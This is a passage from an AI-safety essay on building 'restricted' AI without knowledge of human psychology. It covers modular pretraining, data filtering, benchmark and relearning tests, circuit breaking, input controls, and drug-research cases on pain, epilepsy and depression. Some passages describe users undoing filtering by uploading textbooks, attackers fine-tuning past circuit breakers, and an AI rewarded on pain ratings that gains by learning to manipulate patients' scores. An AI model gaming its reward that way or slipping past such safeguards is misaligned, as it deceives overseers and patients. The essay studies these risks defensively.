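Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer an alternative to deleting sensitive text from the training data. They add small modules to a language model, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, text about virology always trained the virology module but trained the shared part of the model only half the time. Anybody running the model can then switch off the module, which removes most of the model's ability in virology. In models with up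 to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of data filtering. The method also produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

The modules had a clear advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels and measured how much each model still knew about the unwanted subjects. The filtered models knew as much as a model given 85% of the ordinary training, while the modular model with its modules switched off knew as much as one given 60%. The researchers attribute the difference to modules absorbing much of the unlabelled text about a subject once they have begun to specialise in it.

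That could help in neuroscience, where labels will often be wrong. A developer could train a "behaviour" module and delete it before anyone uses the system. But the method requires training on material that a restricted AI is never supposed to see, and by design some of it reaches the shared part. Roland and colleagues also warn that closely overlapping abilities may not separate cleanly under any method. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which are much easier to tell apart than a synapse's response to dopamine and an animal's response to reward.

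Leaving passages out of training from the start is better than using modules for a system whose main purpose is to lack human models. Modules are more useful to a company that wants to sell the same model with and without psychology.

### How much gets through

Suppose a developer has 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, and 30% of them, or 390 million, concern behaviour. A filter that catches 90% of the behaviour tokens misses 39 million, about 300 books of 100,000 words each.

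| Behavioural text caught | Tokens that remain | Share of the filtered training set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 million | 4.1% |
| 99% | 3.9 million | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 390,000 | 0.04% |

The shares are optimistic because they are calculated as if the filter deleted nothing else. To catch more behavioural text, the developer has to delete passages that the classifier rates as less likely to be behavioural, and many of those will be harmless. If catching 99% of the behavioural text also meant deleting a fifth of the other 910 million tokens, the developer would lose 182 million tokens of good neuroscience to remove another 35 million tokens of behavioural text.

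A model can learn something about a subject from about 40 million tokens. Roland and colleagues used that many for each of their sensitive subjects, alongside 16 billion tokens of general text. Models that trained on a subject's tokens predicted text on that subject measurably better than models that didn't. Rathi and Radford cite an older example, in which the language model GPT-2 learned basic French from small amounts of French in English documents.

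A filter will mostly miss the passages that look least like psychology, such as a measurement of distance travelled in an arena. The model may learn less about people from these than it would have from the average deleted passage. The developer can't tell how much less from the token count, and so has to test the trained model.

### BrainBench

BrainBench, a set of questions from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), is a good starting point for testing what a model has learned. For each of its 200 main items, a neuroscientist took the abstract of a paper published in 2023 and changed the result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase or swapping two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one.

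The items come from five subfields: cellular and molecular; systems and circuits; behavioural and cognitive; the neurobiology of disease; and development, plasticity and repair. The first three closely match the three tiers, while the other two cut across them.

A language model doesn't have to answer in words. The researchers calculate how surprising it finds each version, and count the less surprising one as its choice. The measure is called perplexity:

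perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is convenient for testing a restricted AI, which may never have learned to answer questions.

The language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from the top fifth of self-rated expertise for each item raised the human score to 66.2%. The models scored higher than the experts in every subfield. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods to predict the result.

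These 2024 results come from models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old. Newer models would probably score higher, but part of the gain might come from memorization, since their training data may include the original papers. Developers using the test today should write new items from papers published after their model's training data ends.

### A model that has read only neuroscience

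In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a model with just 124 million parameters only on neuroscience papers, totalling 1.3 billion tokens. It scored 63% on BrainBench. With 200 items, the margin of error is nearly 7 points either way, so the model was about level with the experts and clearly better than guessing. A version with 774 million parameters, trained on the same papers, beat the experts.

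The small model reached 63% only after the researchers changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A standard tokenizer breaks up many technical terms, but one built from neuroscience papers keeps more of them whole, so the model can learn more from limited training text.

This result is encouraging for restricted AI because it shows that a model can learn useful neuroscience without training on novels, forums or newspapers, which are full of psychology. But the papers came from every part of neuroscience, including the study of human behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well a model would do if trained on the cellular papers alone, or what it would learn about people. Luo, Sun and Love planned to add psychology papers and see whether the score changed. A developer of restricted AI needs to remove the papers on human behaviour and see whether the score changes.

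### Scoring every subfield

The developer could train several small models of the same size on the same amount of text and give each the questions from all five subfields.

| Training text | What its scores are for |
|---|---|
| Cellular papers with behavioural passages removed | Testing the restricted model itself |
| The same cellular papers, uncut | Measuring how much the filter achieved |
| Papers from all five subfields | Showing what a model of this size can learn |
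| Papers from an unrelated science, such as plant biology | Measuring how far the general habits of scientific writing help |

The plant biology model is necessary because abstracts follow patterns. Authors tend to report results that fit the hypothesis stated in the opening sentences, so a model could score above 50% on questions about behaviour without knowing anything about behaviour. The difference between the restricted model's score and the plant biology model's is what cellular neuroscience adds.

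Each model also needs a tokenizer built only from its own training text. A tokenizer built from text across all of neuroscience would probably store common psychological terms as single units, which would give the model a list of the words the filter was meant to remove.

BrainBench is too small for this comparison. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

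The 200 items average 40 per subfield, although the split is uneven and favours behavioural and cognitive work. With 40 items and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is 15.5 points either way. A restricted model that scored 60% on behaviour could therefore be anywhere from chance level to better than the human experts.

Cutting the margin of error to 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 385 questions per subfield and 1,925 in all. Comparing two models requires more questions because both scores are uncertain. If the errors are independent, a 5-point margin on the difference between them requires about 770 questions per subfield. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number, since hard questions tend to be hard for both.

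Writing so many questions by hand would be slow. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write another 100 items for BrainBench and judged them close in quality to the human-written ones. AI could therefore draft many of the questions for neuroscientists to check.

### Predicting choices and relearning psychology

Even perfect scores in every subfield would be little direct evidence that a model can predict human decisions. A typical question on behaviour is about which brain region was active or whether a drug improved memory. A model could answer it correctly and be unable to predict what anyone will buy, or might get it wrong and still predict people well.

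The developer needs to test the restricted model on real choices, such as those in the transcripts used to train Centaur, that were kept out of its training data. The score should be the number of bits of information about each choice that the model adds to what the situation already provides. A model trained only on text about cells won't have learned what a slot machine is, so the developer would have to rewrite each task in plain symbols, with numbered options and numerical rewards.

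This test needs fewer resources than writing expert questions. A predictor that is right on 60% of evenly split choices provides 0.029 bits of information per choice. About 375 choices are enough for the 95% margin of error around that figure to just exclude zero, and about 12,600 would measure it to within 0.005 bits. The choices should come from many people, because choices by the same person are related, but existing collections contain millions of choices.

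The test should also account for shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on their four-option test of biological knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In choice data, the obvious shortcut is to predict that people will repeat their last choice. The developer should report how far the restricted model beats both that rule and a coin toss.

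A low score could still mean that the model has relevant knowledge but can't use it in this format. To check, the developer can train a copy of the model on a little psychology, measure how quickly its predictions improve, and do the same with the plant biology model. If the restricted model needs 100,000 tokens to reach a level that the plant biology model reaches after a million, it had a head start. That head start might come from psychology that the filter missed or from procedures described in cellular papers, and both matter if small leaks are a concern. The developer should delete the trained copies afterwards, because they are no longer restricted.

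Researchers have used relearning tests mainly to see how easily someone could undo a safeguard. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one on medical text. Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge in place, which is another reason to filter before training.

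The amount of text a model needs to relearn a missing subject depends heavily on how relearning is measured. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that 300 million tokens were not enough to restore the missing knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as the missing subject in models with about a billion parameters. Its document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens, and its token-filtered model after 230,000. But *DETER* measured how well the models predicted medical text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured correct answers to questions. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. The relearning test for a restricted AI should therefore measure how well it predicts people's choices rather than psychological text.

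Glarou and Jaggi also slowed relearning by adjusting the model at intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents. This raised the number of tokens needed for relearning to 2.09 million. The method is a poor fit for a restricted AI because it brings the deleted documents back into training, and nobody has shown that a model learns nothing from a text when it is trained to predict that text less well.

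### Why a pass is not proof

A system that passes all these tests may still have a human model. The choice test measures prediction, so it can miss knowledge that is useful only for steering people. Testing for steering directly would mean letting the system try to influence volunteers, which few developers would want to do with a powerful system.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones either. Filtering became more effective as model size increased in the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, but the largest model in either had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. It might also infer some of the missing material from scattered hints in the remaining data. The developer should repeat the tests on the full-sized system,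 and again whenever that system is given more time or computing power to reason.

A system that has learned no psychology in training can still use psychological material it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions on dangerous biology, first alone and then with a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model. A user could undo much of the filtering in the same way by uploading a marketing textbook to a restricted AI or connecting the AI to a search engine.

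O'Brien and colleagues partly prevented this with circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. It stopped the models from using the passages, but failed when an attacker also fine-tuned the models. Like a behaviour module, circuit breaking needs examples of the unwanted subject, so it raises the same problem.

Controlling what the system reads is simpler. The developer can keep it off the internet, give it a fixed library of admitted papers, and run every request and document through the filter used on the training data. The filter has to run for as long as anyone uses the system and cover the overseers' own comments too. Overseers may also notice a leak in the system's written reasoning. A model that has never learned psychology would have to work through an uploaded textbook step by step, and Rathi and Radford expect such reasoning to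 make misuse of a filtered subject easier to detect.

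## Drug research on pain, epilepsy and depression as worked cases

Hubinger listed cures for major illnesses among the benefits of STEM AI, so drug research is a fair test of what a restricted AI could do. In a typical project, researchers choose a target (the molecule in the body that the drug will act on), design a compound, test it in cells and then in animals, and measure whether it helps patients. The projects below, on pain, epilepsy and depression, all involve ion channels, so they start in the molecular tier. In each, people would run the laboratory and the trials, while the AI would design compounds and interpret data.

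### The families who felt no pain

Nav1.7, one of nine types of sodium channel in humans, is abundant in nociceptors, the sensory neurons that respond to tissue damage. Its importance became clear through a ten-year-old street performer. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) report that he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals without feeling pain. He died at about fourteen, after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him.

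Researchers studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan, none of whom had ever felt pain. The children could feel touch, tickling and pressure. When a doctor squeezed an Achilles tendon or pressed a thumbnail into a fingertip, the children noticed but did not find it unpleasant. The older ones had learned to act hurt after a football tackle, so someone who only watched them might have missed the condition.

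The affected children shared a stretch of DNA containing about 50 genes. In each family, a different mutation cut short *SCN9A*, the gene for Nav1.7. Cox and colleagues put healthy and mutant versions of the gene into human kidney cells and measured the sodium current. Adjusted for cell size, the current was 373 units in cells with the healthy gene, 5 or 6 in cells with a mutant one, and 3 in cells with neither.

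A restricted AI could have interpreted those currents but not chosen the target, because the search began with what people said they felt. Matching the DNA to the condition requires a list of who is affected. Ordinary genetics software can do the matching, so the rule against giving a restricted AI individual genomes with diagnoses hinders this research little.

### Why drugs against Nav1.7 disappointed

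Nav1.7 looked like an ideal target because the affected children were otherwise healthy. But Pfizer's PF-05089771, the first selective Nav1.7 blocker to reach large trials, relieved much less pain than expected. It is still unclear why such drugs have failed, according to *Modulation of human dorsal root ganglion neuron excitability by Nav1.7 inhibition* (Fujita, Jo and colleagues, 2026).

Several possible reasons are purely physical. *Recent advances in the pharmacology of voltage-gated ion channels* notes that drugs like Pfizer's bind so tightly to blood proteins that less than 0.01% of the drug stays free to reach the channel. More of a later Genentech drug stayed free, but it damaged the liver and lowered blood pressure. Nav1.7 is also present in neurons that do not sense pain, which may explain the fall in blood pressure.

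Fujita and colleagues found another possible reason in sensory neurons from human donors. Blocking Nav1.7 made the neurons harder to trigger, but 29 of the 31 that normally fired repeatedly under a steady current still did so. Blocking a related channel, Nav1.8, reduced repeated firing much more. The Nav1.7 blocker was also about three times weaker at body temperature than at 22°C, the temperature at which most laboratories had tested such compounds.

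The children had also lacked the channel all their lives, which a drug cannot reproduce. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* describes mice in which the loss of Nav1.7 reduces pain partly through the body's own opioids. A drug that blocks the channel for a few days may not have this effect.

Animal tests had been encouraging, but *Chronic Pain* points out that they mostly used young male rodents and measured responses to a painful stimulus, whereas many patients in the trials had lasting pain with no obvious trigger. A restricted AI could learn how quickly a mouse pulls its paw away from heat, because that is a reflex. It could not judge how well the reflex represents burning foot pain that keeps someone awake for years, so people would have to.

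### Suzetrigine and the pain scale

Researchers had more success with Nav1.8, which occurs almost entirely in sensory neurons outside the brain and spinal cord. *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* (Bravo, Ajala and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on suzetrigine, a drug that blocks this channel. In human neurons, 0.68 nanomolar suzetrigine halves the Nav1.8 current. The drug is more than 31,000-fold selective for Nav1.8 over every other sodium channel, because it attaches near four amino acids that the others lack at that site.

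A restricted AI could do this kind of design well. It needs protein structures, binding strengths and current traces, and the developer can allow all of them. Bravo and colleagues credit artificial intelligence and better pictures of the channels with helping researchers develop more selective blockers.

The mouse version of the channel is about 500 times less sensitive to suzetrigine than the human version, so the drug's developers relied more on data from the human channel when they chose a dose. Those data involved the least behaviour and were the most useful for choosing the dose.

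Researchers then used patients' ratings to judge whether the drug worked. In *Suzetrigine, a Non-Opioid NaV1.8 Inhibitor for Treatment of Moderate-to-Severe Acute Pain* (2025), Bertoch, D'Aunno and colleagues gave suzetrigine, a placebo or an opioid combined with paracetamol to 1,118 people after a tummy tuck and 1,073 after bunion surgery. The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 over 48 hours, and the researchers added up the improvement, weighted by time. Suzetrigine beat placebo on this total by 48.4 after the tummy tuck and 29.3 after bunion surgery, an average of about 1.0 and 0.6 points on the scale over the 48 hours. A typical patient on suzetrigine improved by two points in 119 minutes after a tummy tuck and 240 minutes after bunion surgery, compared with 480 minutes on placebo in both trials.

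Suzetrigine did not relieve pain better than the opioid combination in either trial. Bertoch and colleagues call the pain relief similar, but figures in Bravo and colleagues' review show that the opioid combination did better after bunion surgery, by 20.2, or about 0.4 points on average.

The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved suzetrigine for moderate to severe short-term pain on 30 January 2025. IASP's *FDA Approves Non-Opioid Treatment for Moderate to Severe Acute Pain* calls it the first non-opioid painkiller of its class approved in over two decades. Its maker, Vertex (2026), reported more than 750,000 prescriptions in the third quarter of 2026.

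Suzetrigine has done less well against long-lasting pain. Bravo and colleagues describe a 12-week trial in people with pain from a pinched nerve in the lower back. Pain ratings fell by 2.02 points on suzetrigine and 1.98 on placebo. Recordings from cells would not predict the improvement on placebo. A restricted AI would therefore overestimate how much of the improvement the drug had caused, unless people designed the trial and interpreted the ratings.

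### Dravet syndrome and counting seizures

Epilepsy research relies less on what patients report. Dravet syndrome is a severe form of epilepsy that begins in infancy or early childhood and affects between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000 people. According to *Clinical advances of RNA therapeutics for treatment of neurological and neuromuscular diseases*, 80–90% of patients have a new mutation in *SCN1A*, the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.1. Doctors can choose this target from visible seizures and a gene test, without asking patients how they feel.

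The mutation that causes Dravet syndrome usually disables one of a child's two copies of the gene for Nav1.1, a sodium channel. Many epilepsy drugs block sodium channels, but according to *Precision Therapeutics for Monogenic Epilepsies*, these drugs can make Dravet seizures worse. Nav1.1 matters most in inhibitory neurons, which restrain other neurons. These neurons already have too little of it, so blocking it can weaken that restraint further. A restricted AI could work this out from cell types and circuits alone.

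Zorevunersen, the most advanced treatment aimed at the cause, makes the healthy copy of the gene produce more channels. A cell copies a gene into RNA before building the protein, and some of the *SCN1A* RNA includes an extra segment with an early stop signal, so it produces no working channel. Zorevunersen is a short synthetic strand that sticks to the RNA and makes the cell leave that segment out. Designing such a strand depends on gene sequences and chemistry, so a restricted AI could do it.

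The results in cells and animals also involved no psychology. *From Symptomatic Therapies to Disease-Modifying Approaches for Neuronal Sodium Channel Disorders* reports that zorevunersen cut the share of faulty RNA in cells from about 60% to under 5%. About half of mice with a version of the syndrome normally die by the fourth week, and the drug prevented those deaths. It also reduced the seizures that electrodes picked up in the animals' brains, and a restricted AI could count those seizures itself.

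Seizures are harder to count in children. *Antisense Oligonucleotides in Genetic Epilepsies and Developmental and Epileptic Encephalopathies* describes early trials in 81 patients aged 2 to 18. Among those who started on the 70-milligram dose, convulsive seizures fell by a median of 59% to 91%, depending on the month, over the first 20 months of extended treatment. Everybody knew that the children were getting the drug, and *Antiseizure Medications in Development* cautions that caregivers' expectations could explain part of the fall. Patients who join a trial when their seizures are unusually frequent also tend to have fewer later, whatever the treatment.

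EEG would remove some of this judgement, but few children could wear electrodes for 20 months. The next trial, EMPEROR, deals with the problem by comparing the drug with a sham procedure in 162 children.

Even a perfect seizure count would miss part of Dravet syndrome. *Targeted Molecular Strategies for Genetic Neurodevelopmental Disorders* lists declining mental abilities and disturbed behaviour among its features. The early trials therefore also measured everyday skills and quality of life and reported improvements in both. A restricted AI could analyse the seizures, but people would have to judge whether a child's life had improved and whether the improvement justified repeated injections into the spine.

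### Ketamine and the mood questionnaire

Anaesthetists have used ketamine for more than fifty years. It blocks the NMDA receptor, a channel that detects when two neurons are active together. Animal studies suggested that such blockers might treat depression, and researchers then gave patients low doses of ketamine. *Innovative approaches to treatment-refractory depression* describes a first controlled trial in seven people and a later one, led by Carlos Zarate, in 18 people whom other treatments had not helped. In the later trial, 71% had responded a day after a single infusion of ketamine, while none had responded to saline. A week after the ketamine infusion, 35% still met the standard for a response.

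A response here means that a depression score has fallen by at least half. *Effects of Low-Dose and Very Low-Dose Ketamine among Patients with Major Depression* defines remission as a score below 10 on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which runs from 0 to 60. A clinician fills in the scale after asking about sadness, sleep, pessimistic thoughts and the like. In *Volumetric changes in subcortical structures following repeated ketamine treatment*, experienced psychiatrists did the scoring, and their scores agreed closely with one another. The trial's result depends entirely on this human data.

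Patients' expectations also affect the scores. Ketamine can cause euphoria and distorted perception for an hour or two, so people can often guess that they have received it. James Murrough and colleagues therefore compared it with midazolam, a sedative with noticeable effects of its own, in 73 patients. *Clinical Efficacy of Ketamine for Treatment-resistant Depression* reports that 64% responded to ketamine and 28% to midazolam. Expectation may explain some of the gap between that 28% and the zero for salt water in Zarate's trial, though the two trials differed in other ways. The benefit of a single dose also fades. *Efficacy of single and repeated administration of ketamine* reports a pooled effect across several trials of 0.89 standard deviations after a day and 0.38 after a week.

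A restricted AI could design a compound that blocks the NMDA receptor and predict the current that remains, as easily as it could do the chemistry for suzetrigine. It could also study the later steps researchers have proposed, in which glutamate acts more strongly on other receptors and neurons grow new synapses. But it could not confirm that any of these steps improves mood. Memantine, a dementia drug, blocks the same receptor but did no better than placebo against depression in a small 2006 trial that Zarate also led.

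Animal tests do not replace reports from people. *NMDA Receptor Antagonists for Treatment of Depression* (Ates-Alagoz and Adejare, 2013) reviews "antidepressant-like" effects of NMDA blockers in animals. One common method is the forced swim test. Researchers put a mouse or rat in water that it cannot climb out of and time how long it struggles before it floats. They came to trust the test because drugs already known to help depressed patients make the animals struggle for longer. The label "antidepressant-like" therefore depends on earlier reports from people, and a restricted AI would have only the recorded times.

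### Why the same tier gives different answers

The table shows who could do most of the thinking at each step. "AI" means a restricted AI, and "people" includes people using other software.

| Step | Pain | Dravet syndrome | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | People, who supply reports of what hurts | Shared: people diagnose, the AI traces the effect of the gene | People, who supply reports of mood |
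| Molecule design | AI | AI | AI |
| Cell tests | AI, from currents and firing | AI, from RNA and channel counts | AI, though no cell result shows a change in mood |
| Animal tests | Shared: the AI measures reflexes, people judge their relevance | AI, from survival and recorded seizures | People, who decide what the behaviour stands for |
| Measure of success | People, through ratings from 0 to 10 | Shared: the AI counts recorded seizures, people judge development and quality of life | People, through clinical interviews |

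Entanglement depends on more than the tier. The three columns match for molecule design and nearly match for cell tests, but they differ at the other steps, where the work depends on how researchers recognise the illness and any improvement in it.

Ketamine shows this within a single drug, which acts on the same receptor whether it is used as an anaesthetic or an antidepressant. Anaesthesia succeeds if the patient stays unconscious and still during surgery. Monitors can track much of that, and a model of it would contain little information about what people want. Treatment for depression succeeds only if the patient describes life as less bleak. A developer could let a restricted AI work on ketamine as an anaesthetic but not as an antidepressant.

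How success is measured also affects what a capable AI has reason to learn. Suppose a developer rewards the AI for lowering pain ratings. A drug that reduces firing in nociceptors would lower them, but so would one that makes patients euphoric, forgetful or eager to please the nurse. The AI therefore gains by learning what makes people give good scores, which is also the problem with the transit designs. An AI rewarded for reducing the current through Nav1.8 gains nothing from such knowledge.

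### Handing over a bare specification

A developer can keep the human parts of a project away from the AI by giving it only a specification. For suzetrigine, people might have asked for a compound that halves the current through human Nav1.8 at 1 nanomolar, has at least 10,000 times less effect on every other sodium channel, and works as a tablet. They could have made this request without mentioning pain. Technicians can check most of these requirements with a patch clamp, which provides the independent audit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted because the result doesn't depend on how persuasively the AI describes its compound.

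The Nav1.7 drugs show how much a short specification can leave out. Compounds that stuck to blood proteins would have met a specification that covered only potency and selectivity. It could also require that enough of the drug stay free in the blood, that the drug work at 37°C, and that it reduce repeated firing of neurons. These are all physical requirements, but researchers learned the importance of some only after drugs had failed in patients.

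An AI given only a specification also cannot tell when people have chosen the wrong target. If asked only for an NMDA blocker, it might offer a drug like memantine as readily as one like ketamine. An AI that understood depression might object or suggest a different approach.

The AI would also learn little from trials. According to *Beyond Opioids*, the earlier, phase 2 trials of suzetrigine calculated each patient's score from 19 pain ratings, which comes to almost 11,000 ratings for 577 patients. If people told the AI only whether a drug had worked, it would get at most 1 bit per drug, or 20 bits for 20 drugs. It would not learn that suzetrigine did better after a tummy tuck than after bunion surgery, which might be a clue about how soft tissue and bone differ. People would have to notice that pattern and turn it into a question about cells.

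More seriously, the AI could not recognise a harmful request. A specification for a compound that strongly activates the mu-opioid receptor looks like any other, whether the person who wrote it wants a hospital painkiller or an addictive street drug. Someone who understands how drugs affect people would therefore have to approve every specification before the AI sees it.
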